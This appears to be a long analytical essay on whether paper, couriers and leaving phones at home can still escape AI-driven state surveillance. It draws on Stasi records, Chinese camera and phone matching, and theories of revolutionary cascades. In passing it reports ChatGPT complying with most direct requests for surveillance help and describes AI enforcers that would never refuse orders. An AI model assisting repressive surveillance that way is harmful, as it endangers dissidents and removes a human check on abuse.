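# Can low-tech evasion still escape AI-scale surveillance? The evidence from historical resistance movements

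## How surveillance works and what low-tech evasion tries to prevent

Surveillance is the systematic gathering and use of information about people, usually to influence or control what they do. For most of the twentieth century, political opponents targeted by a state tried to avoid surveillance by simple means. They wrote on paper, sent couriers, talked face to face, and confided only in small groups of friends. These methods are called low-tech evasion, which today also includes leaving the phone at home. Opponents of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, depended on low-tech evasion, as did many armed insurgents and the readers in the Soviet bloc who copied and passed on uncensored texts, known as samizdat.

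The security services that historical resistance movements faced depended on analyst attention, the staff time available for reading and judging information. Staff had to open letters, listen to tapes and search card indexes by hand. AI-scale surveillance removes much of that labour, because software reads, links and judges records about whole populations. Underground groups have sometimes been the last check on rulers who had removed the others. If low-tech evasion no longer protects them, power concentration, in which one person or a small group holds power that others can no longer check or remove, becomes harder to undo.

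### The four steps

A surveillance service collects traces, links them to a person, interprets them and acts on the result. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed.

A trace is any record that a person's activity leaves, such as a camera image, a phone connection, a purchase or a page of handwriting. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) that the FBI sorts traces by where they come from: cameras and physical observation, electronic devices, financial transactions, travel records and online activity. Much of this is metadata, meaning data about a communication or a movement rather than its content. For communications, the British government's page *Communications data* describes it as "the who, where, when and how". Envelopes carry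 metadata too, but far more organisations now store it. The British *Communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025) counts dating sites, food delivery services, online banks and the owner of any website as telecommunications operators.

Linking means establishing that separate traces belong to the same person or group. Interpreting means deciding what those traces mean. If a man visits a flat every Thursday, analysts can't tell from the visits alone whether he is a courier or a piano teacher. They therefore like to have a pattern of life, a profile of someone's routines built from many traces, which makes changes easier to notice. Acting is what the service does next, from a warning at the door to an arrest.

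Criminal groups can also carry out this kind of surveillance. In 2018 a person connected to a Mexican drug cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to get call records and locations, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel intimidated or killed some potential sources and witnesses. Those people could have been exposed even if they had left their own devices at home, because the hacker started from the official's phone.

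### A leaflet and a card index

In a hypothetical case, a woman leaves a typed anti-government leaflet one evening on the stairs of an apartment block where she does not live. The caretaker finds it in the morning and hands it to a security service that works with paper files.

Officers have collected only the typed sheet and whatever the neighbours remember of strangers on the stairs. To link the sheet to a person, they compare the typing with samples from other machines and search the card index for people with similar opinions. They also have to interpret the sheet, because a lone malcontent, a church group and a foreign service would each call for a different search, and a wrong guess would send them after the wrong people. They can't act against the author until they have a name.

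A case in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, followed much the same pattern. The Stasi Records Archive's *and this was a reason for imprisonment* reproduces the file. Between October 1980 and November 1981 two friends, Rocco Schettler and Enrico Seewald, left more than 400 home-made leaflets on lamp posts, under windscreen wipers and in letterboxes. The Stasi began questioning people in the area the day after the first batch. Its examiners worked out that one typewriter was a model made since mid-October 1977, and that it printed an "a" and a "d" with shortened lower strokes. They could use these details to recognise the typewriter, but not to locate it. Officers could use the central index of persons to find a case number and then a file, but only if they already had a name. In August 1981 the district chief had to tell his officers not to look exclusively in church circles. Identifying the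 pair took a year, and the court sentenced them to four and a half and five years in prison. Nobody now knows which clue led to them, because the files have a gap at that point.

Otto and Elise Hampel evaded capture in wartime Berlin for about two years. From September 1940 they left postcards and more than 200 handwritten leaflets in mailboxes and on staircases, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Otto Hermann Hampel*. The Historical Association's *Otto and Elise Hampel* says the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, was convinced that a gang of communist agents was at work. The Gestapo had plenty of evidence but misread it. The search ended when someone saw the couple putting out cards in the district of Schöneberg and reported them, according to the Berlin memorial text *Elise und Otto Hampel*. The regime executed both in April 1943.

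Linking by hand could also take years. Van Stappen, in *Analysis of Suspect Documents*, describes an intelligence officer who spent two years trying to learn who had written an address and a first name on a scrap of notepaper. He gathered handwriting from likely places, and some of it matched. The matches traced the writer through several countries but didn't reveal his name. The officer learned it only when he got hold of a letter the man had sent to an acquaintance, which gave his full name and address. A service could hardly put that much work into every leaflet.

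### The same leaflet among cameras and phones

If the woman carried the same paper leaflet into a city with cameras at the gates, phone scanners and AI models, a camera would record her face and a scanner would log her phone before anyone had a reason to suspect her. The service could go back to those records after the caretaker called. In testimony to Congress, Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, argues that before smartphones, tracking any one person took a lot of work and nobody could collect the data retrospectively (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). That is too strong for people on whom the Stasi already kept a file, but it holds for the everyday movements of everyone else.

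Surveillance systems can link a face to a phone by recording how often the two appear together. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) describes the database behind four cameras and two phone scanners at the gates of an apartment complex in Zhengzhou. Whenever a face and a phone appeared at the same place and time, the system raised its estimate of how likely they were to belong together. One match is weak evidence, since several people may pass a gate at once, but repeated matches are stronger because the other people near the phone change. Over four days in April 2019, the scanners logged more than 67,000 phones and the cameras captured about 8,700 distinct faces. The system matched some 3,000 phones with faces, with varying degrees of confidence.

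For the leaflet, software could list everyone who entered the block between the caretaker's last round and the discovery, remove residents and regular deliveries, and rank the rest by how far the visit departed from their pattern of life. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, also has an electronic system that checks typescript against stored samples, a comparison once done by hand. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could compare the leaflet's wording with what people on the list have posted online. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous online accounts to named people this way in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, though a posting history reveals far more than one sheet of paper. The officer would start with a short list of names and addresses, instead of having to question a whole neighbourhood as his predecessor did.

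Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes how police used such a system to trace a young man named Zhang after he protested in Beijing in November 2022. He had covered his face with a balaclava and goggles, and when plainclothes officers seemed to be following him, he changed jackets in some bushes and lost them. The police called the next day and told him his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later, three officers knocked at his door, although he had not said where he lived. His disguise had helped him evade the officers in the street, but it could not hide his phone's location.

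If instead the woman carried no phone and there were no cameras in the block or the streets around it, the service would again have only a sheet of paper and the neighbours' memories. A model could still study the wording, but it would have no phone or camera records to place her on the stairs.

### What each simple means attacks

People use paper, couriers and face-to-face talk to try to prevent collection, by leaving no trace where the service can pick it up. Residents of another Chinese apartment complex avoided collection by using doorstops. After the management replaced their key cards with face scanners, Mozur and Krolik found several doors propped open, so people came and went without a scan.

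False names work against linking, because the trace exists but can't be tied to a person. A mask does the same for a camera image. Innocent cover works against interpretation, since the service may see the meeting and know everyone at it but take it for a birthday party. The blank sheets of paper that Chinese demonstrators held up in 2022 also belong here. Everybody understood them, but, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out, they put no forbidden content into writing. Hiding works against action, because the service knows who did what but cannot catch the person.

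Small groups and silence limit the damage after something has gone wrong. An interrogation is an action against one person and also a way to collect traces of everyone that person knows, but a prisoner who knows only three names can't give away more than three.

These methods also fail in different ways. Paper messages protect people only while their route, including the courier's walk, leaves no trace. A false name fails once any record links it to the real one, and that record may sit in storage for years before anyone looks at it. Cover works until someone has a reason to look more closely.

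### Two kinds of mistake

A service that flags suspects can flag an innocent person (a false positive) or miss a real opponent (a false negative). Anyone in the Karl-Marx-Stadt church circles whom the Stasi suspected of writing the leaflets was a false positive, while Schettler and Seewald were false negatives for a year.

Two measures summarise such errors. Precision is the share of flagged people who are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets who are flagged. If five people in a city leave leaflets and the software flags ten people, including four of those five, precision is 40 per cent (four of ten) and recall is 80 per cent (four of five). Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a hit. According to Google's teaching material on machine learning, raising the threshold tends to produce fewer false positives and more false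 negatives, and lowering it tends to do the reverse. The outcome also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, because a search for something very rare turns up many false alarms.

Low recall directly protects the person hiding, but low precision protects her only if the service has to check its hits by hand or minds punishing the wrong people.

### What AI changes, and what it leaves alone

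AI changes collection less than any other part of surveillance. A model can't analyze a conversation held in a room with no microphone, phone or informer, although the participants may have left traces on their way there. AI affects collection indirectly. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that governments will want to gather more data once software can transcribe and sort it, an argument that Yank-Jacobs (2026) takes up in *The age of spying*. AI is also making surveillance expertise easier to get. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance tasks.

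The larger change is in linking and interpreting data. Most people used to be protected because analysts' time was expensive. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity", meaning that identifying someone was possible in theory but too expensive to do broadly. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) warns that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Guariglia gives an example in which a model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from website visits, reactions to the mosque's posts and the phone's location during services, though no single item shows this. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes a police platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang that already combines cameras, Wi-Fi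 data and checkpoint records to flag people as risky.

Some kinds of interpretation are easier to automate than others. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider AI good at confirming who someone is when the police already have a suspect, but far less reliable at sifting millions of ordinary people for the few who might be dangerous. People disagree about how much of that gap better models can close, and much of the case for or against low-tech evasion depends on the answer.

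Acting against people identified by surveillance still mostly takes officers, prison cells and someone willing to give the order. But where travel or payment depends on a digital permit, stopping a person can take as little effort as identifying one. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly kept bank depositors from travelling to a protest by switching their Covid health codes to red. Human review may not slow enforcement much either, since Guariglia finds that officials short of time or interest tend to rubber-stamp a system's output.

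### Evasion by whom, for how long, and for what

Whether low-tech evasion still works depends on who is hiding and, just as much, on how long they need to stay hidden. Someone the security service has never heard of only needs to avoid standing out, but a known dissident's face, address and friends are already on file. Staying unnoticed for ten years is harder than doing so for an evening, and stored recordings extend the period further because better software can search them again later.

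The demands of evasion also depend heavily on which of four purposes it serves. Someone who only wants to stay free can stop all political activity and give the service little to find. Spreading texts means reaching strangers, so any leaflet that reaches a reader may also reach the police. Schettler and Seewald did this for thirteen months and then went to prison, so they had some success at spreading texts but failed to stay free. A mass movement is even harder to keep secret because strangers must be able to find one another, and whatever lets them do so also lets informers in. Armed action may need secrecy only briefly before an attack, but it draws the service's full attention afterwards.

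The question is whether, for a given person, period and purpose, simple methods can still disrupt at least one of the four steps when software does the linking and interpreting that used to take up analysts' time.

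## Three views on whether evasion can last

People who write about AI and repression disagree about whether low-tech evasion can last. Some expect it to keep working because software that predicts who is dangerous will keep making mistakes and people will keep learning to avoid it. Others argue that evasion worked mainly because human analysts were scarce and expensive, and that AI is making analysis cheap. Scholars of revolutions doubt that finding opponents ever decided whether a regime survived. Few of these writers discuss paper and couriers directly, so applying their arguments to those methods takes some extrapolation.

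### Evasion will keep working

Anastasopoulos and Lian, who study politics and public administration, make the fullest case that AI surveillance has limits that better software cannot remove. They call the main one "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, so the ruler must choose between harassing many innocent people, who grow angry, and missing opponents who may be organising. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but the ruler would still face the same choice.

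Because active dissidents are rare, most alerts will concern innocent people. Officers could check each alert before acting on it, but then alerts would pile up, and the service would lose the speed and scale it bought the software to get.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the police learn that dissidents meet in a certain café and start to flag its customers. If the dissidents hear of it and go elsewhere, the police are left flagging ordinary customers. In China, people have worn masks, used coded language and moved from public posts to private chats. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. Other tactics include leaving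 the phone at home and going back to analogue communication. With each change, the model's training data become a poorer guide to current behaviour. Engineers then have to retrain the model, and large security bureaucracies struggle to keep up.

The data also pass through officials who have careers to protect. Local authorities may hide incidents when Beijing demands stability and inflate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how reliable their products are. Leaders can trust the resulting figures too much because a number from a computer looks more objective than a district chief's report.

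This worry about official records is older than AI. James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* that modern governments try to make society legible by reducing it to categories that officials can count, compare and govern. As Anastasopoulos and Lian summarise him, the trouble starts when rulers impose these simplified categories on people, because they conflict with local knowledge and with how people behave. The Stasi officers in Karl-Marx-Stadt who kept looking for the leaflet writers in church circles made a small mistake of this kind.

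Scott's argument may apply less well to language models than to card indexes. Clerks simplified partly because they could handle only so many categories. A model can read the original letters, reports and transcripts, so it doesn't have to reduce a person to a code, but it still can't recover an incident that a local official left out of the records.

Some quantitative evidence supports the idea that repression spoils the data. A study described in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, used an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. The AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased, because frightened people reveal less of what they think. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when people do reveal their views and a ruler would most need the software, and more data did not easily fix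 it. But recognising forbidden opinions is a different task from working out who left a leaflet. Large language models may also be less affected by this problem, since they learn from text from around the world, including countries where people criticise their governments freely.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Covid controls. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could bar them from travelling or even leaving home. Some people's codes turned red and they went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. As resentment grew, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing in October 2022. Protests broke out in several cities in November, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold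 whiplash" for this pattern, in which rulers tighten control around sensitive moments, then loosen it abruptly as the burden grows.

The episode suggests that crude automated control can provoke unrest, but it offers less evidence about evasion. Lockdowns would have angered people even without software, the economy was under strain, and the police still traced individual protesters, including Zhang.

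On this view, much of the state's control comes from people's exaggerated belief that they are being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could observe any inmate at any time. Citizens who think surveillance is total censor themselves, so the state gets more obedience than its equipment could enforce. The belief can collapse when people watch the system fail, as when officials in Henan misused the health codes, or when street cameras in Tehran failed to stop women from defying the hijab rules. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But people who stop following a computer's advice may still fear the police, and a mistaken arrest may frighten the neighbours as much as a correct one.

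Both authors accept that AI is still useful to a police state. It can filter predictable content and sort leads for human officers, and states often have the advantage when a technology is new. Their dilemma is worst when they are searching for unknown opponents who have not yet done anything. Once someone leaves a leaflet, the service has a place and a time to work back from. If officers only need to find out who was on those stairs that evening, they may have a few dozen people to check instead of a whole population. A silent sympathiser should therefore take more comfort from the argument than someone who has already left a leaflet.

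### AI closes the gaps

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, was early to make the opposing argument. His *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who is spying reports what the person said. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance of everybody cheap, but spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

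Generative AI can do that listening. It can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier admits that the tools miss things and make mistakes, but so do human analysts, and software can be copied a million times. He describes how a service might uncover an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for the people they pass those instructions to. Small groups limit what a prisoner can give away, but a service that can read their messages may learn the structure without arresting anyone.

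Trying to hide can itself leave a trace. Schneier describes two phones that move towards each other, turn off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. Nobody needs to have suspected either owner beforehand, because the records are already stored.

The argument has since spread from conversations to video. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), Schneier notes that AI can now answer plain-language questions about video footage. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley asks readers to imagine several officers on every block and in every park and shop, around the clock, noting what each passer-by is wearing, which is more officers than any state could pay for. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and Penney write that software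 now does work that once required human analysts and makes East Germany's surveillance network look archaic.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of monitoring CCTV with AI. He says that the United States has 100 million CCTV cameras and that no agency has the manpower to monitor them all. He assumes that software examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that each frame comes to 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI models process data), and that a good open-source model costs 10 cents per million tokens. The software would then examine about 3.15 million frames per camera each year at a cost of $315, or roughly $30 billion for the whole country. Patel adds that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the bill to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after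 two. Watching a single camera day and night takes more than four full-time employees, so monitoring every camera this way would take more people than live in the United States.

Patel's estimate covers only the cost of reading images. It leaves out the cost of getting access to cameras owned by shops and householders, sending and storing the pictures, and identifying the people in them. One frame every ten seconds could also miss someone who crosses the picture in five. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, though, the price fall he assumes would make up the difference in a year.

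Dario Amodei points out that under current US law the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that AI could analyse widely available information on a massive scale and infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life", an ability that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote civil liberties law. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes a commentator named Stephenson as saying that surveillance was once limited by how much data could be collected and is now limited by how much can be analysed. If that is right, a tool that makes analysis easy removes the remaining limit.

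Much of this argument rests on what the technology should make possible. The direct evidence comes from narrower cases, such as the face and phone matching at the Zhengzhou gates and the experiments that tied pseudonymous accounts to real names. Both involved people who left plenty of data. A message on paper never enters the database, and Schneier and Penney themselves exempt people who pay in cash from their account of how computers track spending.

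People who think AI closes the gaps can reply that hardly anyone avoids collection altogether. The courier still walks past cameras, and the recipient may carry a phone. In the past, a group could survive a careless moment because nobody was likely to examine the record. If software examines every record, and can do so again years later, the group and everyone it deals with have to be careful every time.

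Schneier and Penney worry most about people who never become dissidents. They describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised his face at a major intersection and displayed it on a large billboard, with his name, his ID number and a message that he was untrustworthy. They argue that such treatment makes people conform, and that conformity does long-term harm. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became acceptable in some countries only after a counterculture had experimented with them while they were illegal. If surveillance frightens people out of experimenting, an opposition may never form.

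Both camps think that much of a surveillance system's effect comes from fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that people fear more than the system can do, so they may become less afraid with experience. Schneier and Penney expect the system to be as capable as people fear. They also say that it has no real historical precursor, so there is little past evidence to test their forecast against.

### Detection was never decisive

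In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) began by asking why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them, and he collected examples. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability and treated the demonstrations already under way as minor disturbances that the Shah's police could handle. Sixteen months later the Shah went into exile. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that Russia's upheaval would come too late for people of his age to witness, and the revolution broke out that February. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

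The Shah's police could see the demonstrators, but nobody could tell how many of the people who stayed at home agreed with them. Kuran attributes this to preference falsification, his term for publicly expressing a political view that differs from one's private view because the consequences of honesty would be too severe.

His model turns this into a choice between two public positions. A person's private preference, *x*, runs from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition). *S* is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person compares two totals and chooses the larger:

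- siding with the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- siding with the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* are what a person gains from being known as a supporter of each side, and each gain increases with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When *S* rises, people gain more from supporting the opposition and less from supporting the government, so those with milder private objections start to change sides. The hope of living under a better government does not affect the comparison, because one person's choice has almost no effect on who rules.

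In these terms, surveillance works mainly by making open opposition riskier. It doesn't have to change *x*, so people can become more obedient without becoming more loyal.

Each person therefore has a threshold, which in the simplest version is the number of other people who must already be protesting before they will join. *COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching text, explains that protesting with a handful of others can get you killed, but there is little personal risk in a crowd of thousands.

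Suppose ten people will each join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes out alone, the person with threshold 1 then joins, and this cascade continues until all ten are in the street. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, nobody would join the first protester. Yet the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, too small a change for an opinion poll to detect.

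| Situation | Thresholds | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One person is slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The more cautious group, and a passing stranger joins in | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 11, with the stranger |
| Police detain the person with threshold 1 from the original group | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
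| Everyone in the original group is slightly more afraid | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |

The example of the stranger shows why a trivial event can bring down a government that looked secure. But detection matters here too, because police can stop the protest by detaining the right person. Making everyone slightly more afraid also prevents it. Police have trouble knowing whom to detain, since people hide their thresholds and may not know them until the day comes. If the police had detained the person with threshold 9 instead, the other nine would still have gone out.

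Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), which argues that people there had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, and made those governments seem invincible. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann's article *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which came in five cycles. Kuran argues that a bigger crowd makes opposition safer and more rewarding, while Lohmann stresses what people learn from the crowd. Each demonstration revealed some of what East Germans had kept to themselves about how bad the regime was, and once this was public, the regime became much harder to sustain. The demonstrations then slowly died away because they had less left to reveal.

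The Leipzig protesters were easy to watch. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, a small congregation had met at St Nicholas' Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country. During the protests that followed, a security force of 8,000 faced the crowd. The travel site Europe for Visitors quotes a Leipzig tourism official who wrote that the force had expected a few "gang leaders" but met much of the population, which made violent dispersal impossible. That can't be quite right, because 8,000 men could have attacked a crowd of any size if they had been ordered to and had obeyed.

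The other half of this view is that a ruler with excellent surveillance still needs people to carry out arrests, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian, who co-wrote the case for lasting evasion, discusses this problem in "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem". The phrase "seeing is not enforcing" comes from the article's summary in Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* (2026).

Patel accepts this as history, and credits the fall of the Berlin Wall to border guards who refused to shoot. He expects future governments to have AI employees that never question an order. Amodei has a similar fear about automated drones, because professionally trained humans are more likely than drones to object to unlawful commands. If they are right, AI may end both the shortage of analysts and the human refusals that acted as a check in 1989.

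Even human enforcers don't always refuse orders. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in January 2026, Iran's cameras could not keep millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces. The protests made hidden discontent public, but the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Kuran's theory is also hard to test. It predicts that revolutions will surprise people but not when they will happen, and a quiet country fits it equally well whether its citizens are hiding their hatred or feel none. AI might even undermine its premise, because a ruler whose software reads private conversations could learn what people really think, and could make concessions or arrest organisers before a crowd forms. The censorship study suggests this would be difficult, since the software did worse where people had more to fear.

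Clandestine groups still have a place in the theory. The blog essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) observes that the Arab uprisings suited cascade models partly because they lacked a strong, organised opposition at first. But Kuran assumes that some nucleus of opposition already exists, around which a larger movement can form. Low-tech evasion is one way for that nucleus to survive the years before an uprising. If AI could find and remove every such group, there might be nobody left with a threshold of 0.

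### Four points in dispute

How much AI threatens evasion depends on what limited past security services. If officers could not read everything they collected, AI analysis removes the main protection resisters had. If they read it but misjudged it, because informers exaggerated or superiors wanted a certain answer, AI will help them less and may make bad reports look more precise than they are. If they understood it but their superiors hesitated to act, better analysis would have changed little. Secret police archives can help distinguish these cases because they sometimes record what a service knew and when.

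Schneier and Amodei mostly describe people who leave rich records. A woman who types her leaflet and leaves her phone at home may leave a single camera image and a page of text. If software can't link the two, she is still protected at that step, however cheap analysis becomes. Patel's prices and Kuran's thresholds can't settle whether software can link such sparse traces. That requires experiments with small amounts of data.

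**Whether a service can clear false alarms cheaply.** Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that somebody must look into each alert, or else the state punishes innocent people and suffers the backlash. If a second model could check each alert against other records for a few cents, the service could flag thousands of innocent people and clear nearly all of them without their ever finding out. That would work only if the other records contained something that distinguishes a courier from a piano teacher. A ruler who is willing to punish innocent people can skip the check.

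Kuran, Lohmann and Lian give reasons why identifying people may not stop them. Too many people may come out at once, and the police may refuse to act against them. These reasons apply much more to crowds than to a leaflet writer or a cell of four, whom a few willing officers can quickly arrest.

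## What the Stasi could and could not see

Few secret police forces have had as many people or left as many records as the Stasi, so its archives are a good place to look for what limited such a force. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, its term for secret informers outside the regular staff, according to the Stasi Records Archive. East Germany had 16.4 million inhabitants, or 180 for every full-time employee. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, puts the figure for the Soviet KGB at 595. Counting unofficial collaborators as well, East Germany had one Stasi employee or informer for every 59 people.

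These totals overstate how many people were watching. The full-time staff included typists, bodyguards, night watchmen and border passport officers. In *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (ed. Spiekermann, 2014), the historian Gary Bruce uses a lower count of 173,000 informers. About 30,000 only lent the Stasi a room for meetings, and another 33,300 reported in general terms on society, which leaves roughly 110,000 informers in the usual sense. In the rural district of Perleberg, 18 operational officers covered some 90,000 people, or about 5,000 each.

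### The path of a report

A report usually began with a meeting between an informer and an officer, often in a borrowed room. The informer gave a spoken or written account, and the officer wrote it up. Bruce found that in 1987 officers in Perleberg held 2,787 such meetings and the district's informers produced more than 5,000 reports. For 18 officers, that is about three meetings and five reports a week each, on top of their other work.

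The report then went into a file with a registration number and a code name. To find it again, officers relied on Department XII, which ran the central card indexes. The F16 index listed people by their real names, the F22 listed cases and the F77 listed aliases. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, there was also an index of streets. To look someone up, an officer sent the person's name and date of birth to Department XII. A clerk looked for the person's F16 card, took the registration number from it and used the F22 to find the case and the unit in charge. The officer then had to ask that unit what it knew. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Operative Auskünfte zur Überprüfung von Personen* includes a Leipzig folder dated July 1988 that contains such requests and Department XII's replies.

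As the leaflet case in Karl-Marx-Stadt showed, the indexes were little use without a name. Even a search by name could fail. If a report about one woman mentioned her neighbour, an officer would find it under his name only if somebody had made a card or a copy for him. The central index covered about six million people, a million of them West Germans, but when people ask to see their file, the archive often finds no more than a single card. The service's units also kept their own indexes. The Stasi Records Archive holds about 41 million cards from some 5,700 separate indexes, so an officer could easily miss something that a nearby colleague had on a card.

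The Stasi also collected what would now be called metadata. Its postal control unit, Department M, compared passing letters with large boards of wanted names and addresses. Staff kept alphabetical cards recording who wrote to whom and added details from the police register of residents. Couriers took selected letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and resealed them. They usually had twelve hours before the post office could begin normal delivery. The cards showed the Stasi who knew whom, provided that people wrote to each other and put a return address on the envelope.

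Mapping a whole group by hand took far longer than checking one name. Suppose an officer needed one hour to find out whether two people knew each other, including the card search, the wait for a reply and a question to an informer. A circle of 30 friends contains 435 pairs, which would take one officer about 11 weeks to check. A circle of 60 contains 1,770 pairs, which would take about 44 weeks. A good informer could have sketched the whole circle in an afternoon, but where the Stasi had no such informer, the work would have grown roughly with the square of the group's size.

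The files run to 111 kilometres of shelving. About 51 kilometres were already in the Stasi's archive in 1989, and the rest was still in the offices of the units that used it. If a metre of shelf holds 10,000 sheets, that is about 1.1 billion sheets. At a minute a sheet, reading them all once would take each full-time employee about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The Stasi could therefore have read all its files once, but it could not have reread them each time an officer had a new question, as software now can.

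The Stasi hoped that computers would help. *»Big Data« als Vision* (Bergien, 2017) dates the start of its large-scale computerisation to 1969 and connects it with complaints about a "flood" of information, which West German police were also making. Individual departments had already started on their own. One group built a database to handle the entry applications that followed the agreements letting West Berliners visit the East. The ministry first tested French machines, then chose Siemens and later switched to East German models.

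By the 1980s the Stasi had an electronic version of its central index of people and was building a larger personal database, the ZPDB. *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia"; Booß, 2021) describes the ZPDB's slow start and the trouble getting officers to accept it. The Stasi also had bad experiences with SOUD, a database it shared with other communist secret services. Most of these systems depended on clerks who copied details from cards into the computer, so a search could find only what someone had thought worth indexing, and the informers' reports stayed on paper.

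### Working in the open

Opposition groups in the 1980s mostly stopped trying to be secret. The Protestant churches were the only large organisations in the country that the ruling party did not run, and after their leaders reached an understanding with the government in 1978, they had some freedom to manage their own affairs. Groups concerned with peace, the environment and human rights met in parish halls, where they did not need the permits required for public meetings elsewhere. They also used the parishes' duplicating machines. Printing normally needed state approval, but churches could produce material for their own use, so the groups marked their newsletters "for internal church information only" and passed them to anyone interested.

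The Stasi could easily collect these newsletters and find out who wrote them, but the groups were trying to make it harder for the state to act. Police who broke up a meeting in a parish hall would provoke a conflict with the church, and West German journalists in East Berlin could report it that evening on television, where most East Germans could see it. Erich Honecker, the party leader, wanted recognition and money from the West. In his chapter of Spiekermann's volume, Jens Gieseke describes Honecker's policy as a mixture of keeping power, winning over the population with social benefits and gaining approval abroad, especially from the West German government. An open group could exploit these aims in a way that a secret one could not, because people had to hear about an arrest before they could protest against it.

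Openness also helped people avoid becoming informers. The Stasi made anyone it approached promise secrecy. A person who told a friend or a pastor was useless as a secret source, and officers generally dropped them. Bruce describes a schoolboy who was so shaken by recruiters that he told his parents immediately. He also says that refusing outright had no bad consequences, although people could not know this at the time.

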